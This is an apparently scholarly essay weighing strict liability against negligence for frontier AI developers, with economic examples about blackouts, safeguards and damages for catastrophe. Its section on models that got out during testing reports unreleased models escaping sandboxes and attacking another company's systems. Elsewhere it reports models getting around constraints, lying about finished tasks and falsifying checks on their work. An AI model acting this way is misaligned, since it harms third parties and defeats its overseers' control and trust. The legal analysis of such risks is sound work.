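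Safety may not have been the only reason for the change. *Just Strict Liability* argues that once judges treat strict liability as a policy tool, they are free to call an activity they favour "ordinarily dangerous" and in effect subsidise it with a lenient negligence rule. Many Americans wanted an aviation industry, and many now want an AI industry. A judge who shares that wish may find it easier to believe that careful developers can control their models.

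### Whether the risk survives reasonable care

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, thinks the current rules miss the main danger. If he runs someone over in his SUV, a court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, he expects a court to ask whether a developer did the usual testing and training before release, but not whether it should have built or released such a model. He wants courts to treat the creation of powerful systems that nobody understands like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where the defendant pays for foreseeable harm however careful he was.

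Weil's argument depends on how poor the usual precautions are. Anthropic told California legislators in 2024 that researchers were still working out best practices in AI safety. A developer could therefore take every precaution its competitors take and still release a model that an attacker could use to shut down a city's power. Weil thinks the responsible choice might then be to wait until the safeguards improve, but courts in negligence suits would rarely consider whether the developer should have waited.

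This is the best argument that AI meets the Restatement's condition about risk, and Weil accepts that courts are likely to find that condition the hard one. A judge would have to find both that the safeguards are weak and that the remaining risk is highly significant. Even if the safeguards usually fail, the remaining risk may be small if an attacker could do little more with the model than with a search engine. Repeatable tests of how much the model helps an unskilled attacker would be useful evidence on this point, as they would be in a negligence trial.

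Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, bases his case on developers' own reports that their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems, that training specifically improves this skill, and that their guardrails are imperfect. He concludes that advanced AI creates "some degree of risk" to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. But some degree of risk remains when a careful person drives a car or sells a ladder, so this would not be enough for strict liability under any of the Restatements. He would also make the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the whole sum from either. This would spare judges and juries from working out what reasonable care means for a technology that changes so fast.

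Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to injuries and property damage, not to stolen data or lost money. He thinks they could extend it, especially when a cyberattack does physical damage. Courts would not need to extend it for the blackout victims, since a death and a burnt-out transformer are both physical harm. The owners of the closed shops and idle factories would probably recover no more than they would in negligence.

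Henson argues that AI's creators do not know what it can do or how it reaches its conclusions, which makes its dangers almost impossible to foresee. She thinks people hurt by certain kinds of AI should therefore not have to prove negligence. Her argument is a good reason to ease the burden on plaintiffs, but it fits awkwardly with the Third Restatement, which requires the risk to be foreseeable. A judge could answer that a developer can foresee the general danger without being able to predict the particular accident, just as someone blasting rock knows that stones will fly but not where they will land.

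Henson's main example is a tool that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, not a frontier model. The tool favoured white patients over Black ones, and she thinks it arguably passes the six-factor test. It would probably fail under Posner's approach, because more careful designers could have chosen a better measure of illness. Researchers traced the bias in a widely used tool of this kind to its designers' use of past medical spending as that measure. Henson would drop the factors about common usage and location, which suggests she does not expect the existing test to cover AI reliably.

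### Sellers, criminals and common usage

Ramakrishnan thinks a court would have trouble applying the doctrine to AI, even if the danger were very great, because courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things strictly liable for what buyers do with them. In 1985 the Oregon Supreme Court rejected such a claim against a gun maker because the danger had to come from the activity itself, not from someone's misuse of a product. A developer that releases a model could argue that it is in the same position. The Third Restatement's wording would help the developer, because a judge has to ask what risk remains when *everyone* uses reasonable care, and someone attacking a power grid is not using reasonable care.

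The comparison with guns is weaker when the developer keeps control of the model. A gun maker cannot take the weapon back after the sale, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can cut an attacker off at any time. The company also carries out every step of the work the attacker asks for, so it is arguably using the dangerous thing itself. Weil argues that nobody can build a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can at least try to block harmful uses. That is a good reason to expect more of AI developers, but it also suggests that care can remove some of the danger, which helps them argue that negligence liability is enough.

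A third party's crime does not always rule out strict liability either. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives storage site near Anchorage to hide their theft. The Alaska Supreme Court still held the site's operators strictly liable, because the risk of an explosion was what made storing explosives hazardous. If an attacker stole the grid model from its developer's servers, the developer would look more like the operator of an explosives storage site than like a gun shop.

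Ball objects that AI is a platform, like electricity, on which nearly all economic activity will depend. The law largely protects companies that provide such platforms from liability for their misuse, and he notes that customers usually cannot sue even over a power cut. But legislators, not judges, created some of this protection. Congress shielded gun makers in 2005, for example, but has passed no such law for AI developers.

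Common usage may be a bigger obstacle. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread quickly to more developers, including foreign ones, until it becomes hard to call the activity uncommon. Weil answers that the activity is plainly not common now, because training and deploying frontier models takes so much computing power. Both may be right, since Ramakrishnan is describing the near future.

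It is also unclear whether a court should count the people who carry out an activity or the people it reaches when deciding if the activity is common. The Second Restatement's commentary treats the use of explosives as uncommon because few people handle them, even though builders rely on them for many ordinary projects. The Third's commentary treats electricity distribution as common because the wires go to nearly every building in a town, even though only one company may run them. Training a frontier model resembles handling explosives in this respect, while a chatbot service that people use every day at home and at work looks more like distributing electricity.

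The reason for the exception supports the narrower reading. Drivers put one another at roughly equal risk, so it is fairer for each of them to bear the harm that careful driving still causes. A frontier developer can put millions of people at risk without facing a similar risk from them, and those people do not create such a risk by using a chatbot for everyday tasks such as finding recipes.

Ramakrishnan also objects that limiting strict liability to dangerous capabilities would leave courts with many hard cases. The ability to design a new pathogen is plainly dangerous and the ability to send emails very well is not, but many capabilities between them are harder to classify. If the ability to attack critical infrastructure without human help is abnormally dangerous, a court must still decide whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code is too, and then flaws in simple code. Ramakrishnan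 thinks a court could decide these cases only by weighing the risk against the reasons for releasing the model, as a jury does in a negligence case.

Other dangerous activities raise the same difficulty, as the list of 125 chemicals did. Courts manage it partly by limiting which harms strict liability covers. In a 1954 case from Washington state, blasting had frightened a farmer's mink, and the mothers killed their young. The court denied strict liability because this was not the kind of harm that makes blasting dangerous. If the ability to attack infrastructure made a model abnormally dangerous, its developer would be strictly liable for a blackout but not for bad medical advice. Classifying every skill correctly would then matter less, though a judge would still have to decide when a model was good enough at attacking infrastructure to count as abnormally dangerous.

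Ramakrishnan may have some influence on how courts settle these questions. He is a reporter for the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, one of the scholars who draft its texts, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Legislators could act without waiting for the project. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would have a state declare frontier AI ultrahazardous.

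### Training, internal use and release

"Frontier AI" covers several activities, and a court would have to say which of them it was classifying.

Training on its own is mostly computation inside a data centre, and it is uncommon because few companies can afford it. If the model can only process text, the main danger to outsiders is theft of the model, which good security can reduce. But developers increasingly train models by having them carry out long tasks with software tools. Such a model can do harm during training, which puts its developer in a position rather like that of Rylands, whose reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine.

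Developers also use their most powerful models internally, mainly for AI research. According to Ramakrishnan, companies have told the testing organisation METR that they have seen models get around constraints, lie about having finished tasks and falsify checks on their work. A developer using its own model has sold nothing, so it cannot claim a seller's exemption. No customer has misused the model, and the activity is uncommon as long as nobody else has a comparable one. Products liability does not cover internal use, so victims have more need of another rule. Internal use is probably the easiest of a frontier developer's activities to fit into the doctrine. The developer's best defence would be that it can isolate and monitor an internal model more closely than one that customers use.

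A closed release lets customers use a model on the developer's servers. The developer keeps enough control to be more than a seller, but it can use that control to reduce the risk. Ramakrishnan describes a powerful model that Anthropic released in June 2026 with safeguards that pass questions on some topics to a weaker model. If measures like this worked well, Posner's reasoning would favor negligence over strict liability. Closed release could also come to count as common usage if courts treat it like electricity. Even under strict liability, customers might not recover, because the Third Restatement generally excludes people who come into contact with an abnormally dangerous activity to benefit from it. The exclusion would not affect the family of the man on the ventilator, because he got no such benefit.

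An open-weight release leaves the most risk that later care cannot remove, because the developer cannot recall the copies or cut off an attacker, and people who have the weights can train away the safeguards. Weil thinks the developer could plausibly be liable even for what someone does with a modified version. But publishing the weights looks most like selling a product, because other people run the model and the harm usually depends on what they choose to do with it. Courts following the existing cases would therefore be least likely to apply strict liability to the kind of release that is hardest to undo. Some people would welcome that result, since outside researchers study open models and defenders use them. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports a worry that strict liability could curtail open-source development.

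The test may also produce different results for two models that a company releases in the same way. A small open model that translates recipes creates no highly significant risk, no matter who runs it. A ruling that covered all "artificial intelligence" would treat it the same as the model that can attack the grid, so a careful judge would probably base the classification on what a model can do as well as on how the developer uses it.

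### Models that got out during testing

Several incidents in 2026 gave both sides new evidence. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes unreleased models that escaped the sealed-off environments where companies test them, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. In the best-known case, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without being told to attack it.

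Porcaro calls that case "a perfect example" of an ultrahazardous activity, but his own account helps the defence. He writes that OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. A company that used more safeguards and watched its tests more closely might have prevented the break-in or stopped it early. Investigators have since published reviews of what went wrong, which Frazier, Salib and Patja (2026), in *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications*, present as accounts of OpenAI's failure to contain the agents it was testing. Anthropic found in its own assessment in September 2026 that a misconfiguration had connected some of its tests to the internet, although it had told the models they were in a simulation. Posner would probably have treated both companies' mistakes as failures of care, like the broken lid of a tank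 car.

Weil's side can answer that leading developers with skilled staff and strong reasons to avoid the embarrassment made such mistakes within a few months of one another. Suppose a company runs 50,000 tests a year and sets up one in 10,000 wrongly. It will have about five escapes a year, however hard its engineers try, so people outside the company face a risk that care does not eliminate. But a court could still call each of the five mistakes a breach, just as a driver who glances away for a second is careless even though every driver does it sooner or later. The victims could then recover without strict liability, provided they could find out what had happened inside the company.

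The misconfiguration explains how Anthropic's models could reach outside systems but not why they attacked them. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A more carefully configured test would have kept the models away from outside systems, but they would still have been reckless. Such recklessness matters more once a company releases an agent to work on the internet, because the company cannot isolate the agent and still sell a useful product. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that such agents will harm third parties.

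The incidents are fairly weak evidence that testing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, since better isolation would probably have prevented most of the trouble. They are stronger evidence about the danger of releasing autonomous agents, though still indirect, because models under test may behave differently from finished products with all their safeguards. Better evidence would be escapes despite strict isolation and constant monitoring, or released agents attacking strangers while doing harmless work for careful users.

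The incidents also make it harder for any developer to argue that it could not have foreseen an escape. That would help a plaintiff under the Third Restatement, which requires the risk to be foreseeable. It would help just as much in a negligence claim, because a company that tested its next model the same way would look plainly careless.

The harm known so far has mostly been to data. Porcaro describes the information taken in the OpenAI case as fairly benign, so a court following the traditional rule, which requires physical harm, would probably refuse strict liability without considering whether reasonable care could have prevented the harm. If a model under test gained access to a power company's controls and caused a blackout, the family of a man whose ventilator lost power could show physical harm. They would still have to persuade the judge that such a model could have escaped even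 a carefully run test.

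## Choosing between negligence and strict liability

A legislature could spare the family that argument by making frontier developers strictly liable. It would first want to know whether negligence or strict liability leads developers to behave better when people disagree about how dangerous their models are.

The best argument for strict liability is that it works without agreement on how large the risks of AI are. Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that officials who write safety rules or approve products have to agree beforehand on how large a risk is and how much to spend on reducing it. Under liability, a developer pays for the harm its model actually causes, so officials don't have to settle those questions first. Weil makes this point about liability in general, but it applies more strongly to strict liability, because a jury in a negligence case still needs some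 idea of how likely the harm was to decide whether a precaution was worth its cost.

Under strict liability, the developer estimates the risk. It usually knows its model better than a judge could, and its own money is at stake. Suppose it sees a one in 500 chance of a $10 billion blackout that a $5 million safeguard would prevent. It expects to save $20 million in damages, so it buys the safeguard. No jury has to decide whether the chance was one in 500 or one in 100,000.

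### When the developer is too optimistic

A developer that sincerely believes the chance is one in 100,000 expects the same safeguard to save it only $100,000, so it leaves the safeguard out. If the worried experts are right and the blackout happens, strict liability will compensate the victims but will not have prevented the blackout.

Competition makes this problem worse. If five companies could release similar models, the one that thinks the danger is smallest will be the most willing to go ahead and will spend the least on safeguards. The public's safety then depends on the most optimistic company's estimate of the danger, which is probably too low.

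Experience corrects some of these mistakes. A company that keeps paying compensation for bank accounts its agents hack will soon revise its estimate of how often they do it. But a company may have no experience of regional blackouts until it causes one. In the second part of his essay on AI liability, Ball argues that managers tend to disregard such extreme risks and that liability alone gives them only a weak incentive to prevent them.

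Weil doubts that negligence would do any better. If companies are bad at estimating risks, he sees no reason why excusing them whenever a court approves of their precautions would help. But his argument leaves out one advantage of negligence, which is that a developer has more to gain from taking the required precaution than under strict liability, because it then escapes liability even for harm that the precaution could not have prevented.

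Suppose monitoring its customers would cost a developer $8 million and lower the chance of a $10 billion blackout from 1% to 0.5%, a reduction worth $50 million. The developer, however, thinks both percentages are ten times too high. Under strict liability, it expects monitoring to save it $5 million, so it doesn't monitor them. Under negligence, if it is sure a court would require monitoring, it expects to save $10 million, its whole expected liability, so it monitors them. If it thought the percentages were a hundred times too high, it would skip the monitoring under either rule.

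This advantage disappears if the developer in the example sees less than an 80% chance that a court would hold it liable for leaving out the monitoring. It could hardly be 80% confident while experts disagree about which precautions are worth taking, unless a regulator or an industry body had already published a clear standard.

### How much to do, as well as how carefully

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell set out what became the standard economic argument for strict liability. He explained that the number of accidents depends on how much of an activity people do as well as how carefully they do it. Negligence law gives people a reason to be careful, but once they are careful enough, they pay nothing for the harm that remains and so do too much of the activity.

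Suppose a developer rents out AI agents in batches of 10,000 and takes every reasonable precaution, but each batch still does an average of $3 million of damage a year to strangers.

| Batch of agents | Developer's yearly profit | Damage to strangers | Profit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 million | $3 million | $7 million |
| Second | $6 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Third | $4 million | $3 million | $1 million |
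| Fourth | $2 million | $3 million | −$1 million |
| Fifth | $1 million | $3 million | −$2 million |

Under negligence, the developer runs all five batches, because each adds to its profit and it pays for none of the damage. The total gain minus the damage is $8 million. Under strict liability, the developer stops after the third batch, and the total gain minus the damage is $11 million. A court applying negligence could reach the same result only by holding that the fourth batch was unreasonable, which courts rarely do.

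The argument matters more when more harm remains despite reasonable care. If each batch did only $100,000 of damage, the developer would run all five under either rule. A sceptic who thinks careful AI development is nearly harmless should therefore expect strict liability to cost developers little beyond lawsuits and occasional payments for harm their models did not cause.

Strict liability also matters more when many people do the dangerous thing. For this reason, *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2019) criticises courts for exempting common activities such as hunting, construction and natural gas transmission. On Shavell's view, the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to more developers would not justify giving up strict liability, though it may well persuade a court to do so.

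Negligence can also lead to too little activity. In *Negligence and Insufficient Activity*, David Gilo and Ehud Guttel describe a factory that could eliminate its pollution by raising its chimney for $120. At low output, the factory makes $1,000 and does $110 of harm, so the chimney isn't worth its cost and the law doesn't require it. At high output, it makes $1,100 and does $130 of harm, so it would have to raise the chimney and would keep only $980. The owner therefore stays at low output, which leaves society with a net gain of $890 instead of $980. Under strict liability, the owner would choose high output and raise the chimney. An AI developer might similarly keep a service small to avoid having to pay for round-the-clock monitoring.

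Companies also choose between safer and riskier ways of doing the same thing, such as running a model on their own servers or publishing its weights. Negligence discourages the riskier way somewhat, by requiring more care. Weil shows that the strength of this effect depends on the safeguards. If each $100 of precaution removes 1% of the remaining risk, a careful company leaves $10,000 of expected harm whether the possible injury is $20,000 or $50,000, so other people are no worse off if it chooses the riskier way. But if later safeguards remove a shrinking share of the remaining risk, the riskier choice leaves more harm behind. In Weil's example, the company bears less than a third of the additional cost of that choice. Published weights probably resemble the second case, because users can train away whatever safeguards the developer paid for.

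### Whether negligence reaches the decision to release

Weil goes further in a July 2026 manuscript, which Ramakrishnan quotes and disputes, arguing that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". If so, a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken, so the victims lose, however dangerous it was to build the model.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He relies partly on *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites Lord Reid's remark in *Bolton v. Stone* that people should not play cricket at all where they cannot do so without substantial risk. California's standard jury instruction is to consider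 what a reasonably careful person would have done, and it does not distinguish between how much someone did and how carefully they did it.

He has found no case in which an AI developer defended its model's dangerous misbehaviour by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. In each case he found, the developer said it had taken reasonable precautions. He thinks a developer that admitted it could not control its model, and released it anyway, would invite punitive damages.

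Ramakrishnan is right that negligence law allows a court to find a release negligent. Weil himself accepts that courts could in principle ask whether a car trip was worth its risk, and says only that they don't. But Ramakrishnan's authorities are weaker than they first appear. The Pennsylvania court was describing a drug that nobody should take, whereas most customers could safely use a model capable of attacking a power grid. In *Bolton*, the defendant, a cricket club, won. The Restatement's commentary, which Ramakrishnan also cites, suggests that a judge may dismiss a claim for policy reasons if the plaintiff objects to the defendant making the product at all.

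Weil has the stronger argument about quantity. A jury might decide that a company should not have released a particular model, but it is unlikely to decide that the company should have trained three models instead of four or served half as many customers. Even to decide against a release, the jury would have to compare the model's expected harm with its benefits to everyone. That comparison requires an estimate of the risk, which a court can avoid making under strict liability.

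### Benefits the developer cannot collect

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes developers bear all the costs of a model when they collect only part of the benefits. Suppose releasing the model that can attack a grid would earn its developer $60 million and give other people $90 million of benefits that they don't pay for. The release is worthwhile if the expected harm is below $150 million. The table shows what a developer would do if it estimated the harm correctly, took reasonable precautions and could pay the damages.

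| Expected harm despite reasonable precautions | Best decision for society | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts judge the release itself | Negligence, if courts judge only the precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Release | Release | Release | Release |
| $100 million | Release | Withhold | Release | Release |
| $1 billion | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Release |

Strict liability leads to the wrong decision when the expected harm is between $60 million and $150 million. Negligence leads to the wrong decision above $150 million if courts won't question the release. When experts' estimates of the harm run from $1 million to $10 billion, most of that span is outside the range where strict liability leads to the wrong decision. But if the developer collected only a twentieth of the total benefit, that range would be $60 million to $1.2 billion.

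Ramakrishnan considers an old answer to this objection, which comes from *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English case about a steam engine that set fire to a haystack. The court said that if the profit from a dangerous machine cannot cover the damage, the machine "is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". This reasoning is sensible if the owner receives all the benefits, but it would be a poor reason to stop making a vaccine, which also protects people who never pay the manufacturer.

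Liability can also change what a model does while it stays on the market. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft. It would also have to pay if its model suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis and the patient died. A developer facing such claims might make its models less helpful. It might also sell to businesses instead of the public, because some members of the public have mental-health problems that a chatbot could make worse.

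Weil thinks the fear of lost innovation is exaggerated. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still have strong reasons to invest in it after paying for the harm it causes. That is a fair answer to the worry that nobody will build powerful models, but a profitable company may still have its model refuse useful requests that expose the company to lawsuits.

Shavell and Weil both recommend subsidies as the remedy. The developer would pay for all the harm, and the government would reward the developer for the benefits it cannot collect, for example with grants, tax credits or prizes. Shavell considers this combination better in principle than negligence because it corrects for both the harm and the benefits.

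Ramakrishnan answers that no government could aim the subsidies precisely enough. Suppose a user asks for security code. Answering such a request earns the developer one cent, is worth $2 to the average user, and causes an average of 20 cents of harm to strangers because a few users are criminals. The model should answer, but under strict liability the developer loses an average of 19 cents each time it does. A $100 million research grant would not change this, since the developer would receive the money whether or not the model answered. The government would have to pay at least 19 cents for each such answer and work out a different payment for every other kind of request.

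Ramakrishnan is surely right that no legislature could run such a scheme. A jury in a negligence case needs some of the same information, because it must know how valuable the answers are to decide whether the model should have answered. But the jury has to consider only the kind of request that led to an injury.

His objection has less force against strict liability for catastrophes alone. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would apply to "catastrophic harm", so existing law would still cover ordinary programming lessons and medical answers. The objection is probably weakest for models a company uses only internally, because the company collects more of the benefit itself and no customer loses a service. It is strongest when attackers and defenders need the same skill, as with the grid model. Ramakrishnan expects that publishing models skilled at hacking may sometimes do more good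 than harm, because defenders could use them too.

### Proving what happened inside the company

A plaintiff has to prove negligence with evidence that the developer mostly controls. In a summary of its model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) calls this an impossible burden, because only the few companies that build the models know how they designed and trained them and what they decided about safety. An economic argument also favors strict liability. Dari Mattiacci, in *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level*, argues that when everyone has been careful, the loss should fall on the party whose actions affect the danger more and whose precautions are harder for a court to check. In the blackout case, that party is clearly the developer, not the man on the ventilator.

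Ramakrishnan would handle the problem within negligence law through a "behavioral malfunction" rule. A plaintiff who showed the model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. The jury could then find for the plaintiff but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

He suggests two ways to define a malfunction. One would cover seriously harmful conduct that would be a crime or a deliberate civil wrong if a person did it, such as theft or blackmail. The other would cover conduct that violates a clear expectation of safety, such as encouraging a user to kill himself. Courts already do something similar under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that carelessness usually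 causes. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2020) had earlier argued that the detailed logs modern machines keep make such inferences easier, so courts need not overturn the ordinary rules of liability.

The inference becomes weaker as developers become more careful. Suppose a careful developer's model encourages suicide once in 100 million conversations and a careless developer's model does so once in 10 million. If half of all conversations are with careless developers' models, about 91% of these malfunctions come from careless developers. If only one conversation in twenty is with such a model, the figure is about a third, which is too low to meet the "more likely than not" standard that normally applies in civil cases. A jury that still found against the developer every time would in effect be applying strict liability. Ramakrishnan accepts that his rule moves negligence somewhat toward strict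 liability. He prefers it partly because a developer with some chance of winning still has a reason to take precautions, even against a disaster it could never pay for.

A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would make AI developers liable for some harms even if they had been careful. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends fraudulent emails and steals people's identities. The developer would be liable if a person who did the same would have committed a tort, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the wrongdoing or could reasonably have foreseen it. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, the developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful.

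Neither proposal would help the blackout victims much, because the attacker intended the harm and the model did what he asked. Their lawyers would have to obtain the developer's records and find an expert to explain them. Ramakrishnan sees some value in this work, since the public and regulators may learn about dangers that a company would otherwise have kept to itself. Under strict liability, lawyers have less reason to look for such evidence. But he doesn't think this benefit justifies making injured people prove more than they otherwise should have to, and the chance of punitive damages already encourages their lawyers to investigate. The complaint in the Raine case, for example, alleges that OpenAI brought a release forward to beat a Google model by a day and overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing.

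### Different rules for different uses

*Rethinking Robot Liability* (Henderson, 2026) gives three reasons not to apply strict liability to every harm from AI. First, AI activities differ too much for one rule, since an AI treadmill is far less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. Second, negligence and products liability have long handled new technologies, legislators can write special rules for potential catastrophes, and insurance covers many losses that are nobody's fault. Third, no theory of tort law explains why someone hurt by an AI system should have an easier case than someone hurt in the same way by a person or an ordinary machine.

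The last reason is a good argument against applying strict liability to everything that uses AI. But advocates of strict liability for frontier models mostly rely on features these models share with other dangerous activities, such as a large risk that remains after reasonable care. Henderson's preference for special legislation on catastrophes also leaves room for a strict liability statute like the model bill.

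In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey would choose among negligence, products liability, strict liability and new legislation depending on the use and the harm. They think scholars have overstated the importance of AI's opacity, because many legal tests concern what the defendant did or how the product performed, not how the system reached its decision. They consider it harder to justify such variety, since courts have been moving towards a single standard of care for centuries.

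Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would have courts and legislators sort cases by the kind of risk that remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. AI financial advice fails his test because a market crash hurts most investors at once, so the company would be insuring losses it could neither control nor spread. Some frontier risks look similar, since criminals could use one model to attack many power grids in the same week. But a developer can do far more to prevent those attacks than a financial adviser can to prevent a crash.

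Weil also distinguishes customers from strangers. Customers can refuse a risky service or demand a lower price for it, so he would keep negligence for most injuries to them. People who live near a failed power grid had neither option. For frontier models, it makes sense to combine his distinction with limiting strict liability to catastrophic physical harm. Strict liability would then apply where the disputed risk matters most, and negligence, perhaps with Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, would cover most everyday uses. A real drawback is that developers might still withhold some models that would have done more good than harm.

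### Fairness to careful developers

Many people think it is unfair to make a company pay when it has done nothing wrong. A developer might test its model for months, follow the best evidence available and still contribute to a blackout. But the man whose ventilator loses power in that blackout did nothing wrong either, and if the developer doesn't pay, his family will usually bear the loss. The public seems to be divided. In *Must Torts Be Wrongs?* (2014), Sanders, Kugler and colleagues reported four studies of accidents between strangers in which a substantial share of people held someone liable who had not been negligent, though the share varied with the situation.

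The developer has a stronger complaint when other people received most of the benefit. If its model gives millions of households a more reliable electricity supply, it can fairly ask why it should pay for all the damage from one blackout. The government could compensate the victims instead, and Ramakrishnan sees a case for a public fund, especially if AI causes widespread unemployment. But he doubts that such a fund should depend on lawsuits or be limited to injuries from AI. The fund would also remove much of developers' financial reason to prevent the harm, unless they contributed according to the danger they created.

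The disagreement among experts makes strict liability look somewhat fairer. Suppose the developer reasonably believed the experts who put the chance of an attack at one in 100,000, and they were wrong. Negligence leaves the losses with the victims, who had no say in which experts to believe, whereas strict liability shifts them to the developer, which chose to rely on those experts and release the model. Strict liability also avoids the risk that jurors who know about the blackout will wrongly call the developer careless. Most developers would probably still prefer negligence, because they would rather risk an unfair verdict than pay every time.

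## Setting damages and insurance for harm too large to pay

Neither rule does much to deter a "judgment-proof" company, one whose assets would not cover the full damages a court could award. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, so once damages exceed the company's assets, a bigger disaster costs them nothing extra. The richest AI companies could pay for a $10 billion blackout but not for a severe pandemic.

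### Choosing between two disasters

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a powerful model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in property damage, while the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

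Suppose the company is worth $800 billion and the riskier release would earn it an extra $1 billion. Its expected liability is 1% of $800 billion, or $8 billion, with either release. It therefore chooses the riskier release, which raises the expected harm to everyone else by $40 billion.

Under negligence, the company might owe nothing if it could persuade a jury that it had been careful. If the safer release lowered its chance of losing in court from 90% to 60%, its expected liability would fall by $2.4 billion, more than the profit it gave up. Ramakrishnan adds that the company's lawyers could then tell executives that following best practice offers some protection against ruin. They could not say this under strict liability, and he expects that programmers and businesspeople, who may worry less about such risks, would then make more of the decisions.

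Negligence has a smaller advantage when a precaution makes a disaster less likely but no less severe. The three safety programmes discussed earlier are of this kind, since they lower only the chance of a $200 billion disaster. Ramakrishnan supposes that the developer has only $5 billion in assets. The table adds the price of each programme to the damages the developer would expect to pay, assuming that courts make no mistakes.

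| Safety programme | Chance of disaster | Cost under strict liability | Cost under negligence if courts require the advanced programme | Cost under negligence if courts require the comprehensive programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
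| Comprehensive | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer buys the basic programme. Under negligence, it buys the advanced programme if the courts require no more than that. The comprehensive programme is best for society, but if the courts require it, the developer buys only the basic one and risks bankruptcy. The developer would buy the comprehensive programme only if its assets exceeded $30 billion under negligence, or $37.5 billion under strict liability. Ramakrishnan is right that negligence does better, but the difference in this example is small.

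A company close to failure may take even larger risks. If a developer will run out of money in six months unless its next model sells, skipping the safety tests might save it. If the model then causes a disaster, the owners lose a company that would probably have failed anyway.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes economic models of this behaviour. In these models, a company that mainly fears being ruined by a lawsuit may take more care than society needs, since an accident would cost it all its future profits. A company that mainly fears running out of money takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict. The paper also cites studies in which companies with thin profit margins had less safe products or more injuries at work. An AI start-up that loses billions of dollars a year while racing its competitors has reason to behave like the company that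 fears running out of money.

Trout, however, doubts that limited assets are the main problem for AI. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, because competition and overconfidence influence them more. He may be right about accidents of that size. But he chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that insurers could cover, and no developer could pay for a disaster costing many trillions.

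### Paying for a disaster that did not happen

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Filan, Weil points out that nobody can sue after human extinction, and that no company or insurer could pay for a million deaths. He proposes collecting damages earlier, after a smaller accident that the developer can pay for. If the same failure could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger harm the developer had risked.

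As an illustration, he supposes that a developer released a model with one chance in 10,000 of causing a million deaths and one in a million of wiping out humanity. Filan suggests valuing each life at $10 million. Weil agrees with the order of magnitude, though he notes that courts tend to award less, largely because they do not count what a life was worth to the person who lost it. The expected losses are then

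1/10,000 × 1 million deaths × $10 million = $1 billion

1/1,000,000 × 8 billion deaths × $10 million = $80 billion

for a total of $81 billion. An expert who thought extinction a thousand times less likely would put the second loss at $80 million and the total at about $1.1 billion. In a negligence case, a jury can often ignore such a disagreement, because a cheap safeguard is worth buying on either estimate. Here the disagreement changes the bill by $80 billion.

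The award would have to be larger still, because the developer pays only if the smaller accident happens. If that accident had a 10% chance, the court would have to award ten times the expected loss, or $810 billion on the first estimate and about $11 billion on the second. If the chance were 1%, the awards would be $8.1 trillion and about $108 billion. The proposal therefore works best when small accidents are common, and works badly when a catastrophe is likely to come without a smaller accident first.

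A developer could also be unable to pay an award of $810 billion. If it were worth $300 billion, it would expect to lose at most a tenth of its worth, or $30 billion, for taking a risk that cost other people $81 billion. That would still deter it far more than current law does. It could pay the $11 billion award in full, so its limited assets would be a problem only if the worried expert is right.

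Weil doesn't think juries need to calculate precisely. A developer responds to the award it expects, so juries can make large errors as long as their awards aren't consistently too high or too low. But the experiments on hindsight suggest that they would be, and people are especially bad at judging tiny probabilities. If jurors treated a one in a million chance as one in a thousand, the $80 billion would become $80 trillion. Weil would have jurors ask what the developer should have thought when it released the model. They could treat the accident as evidence of the danger, but should be careful not to give it too much weight.

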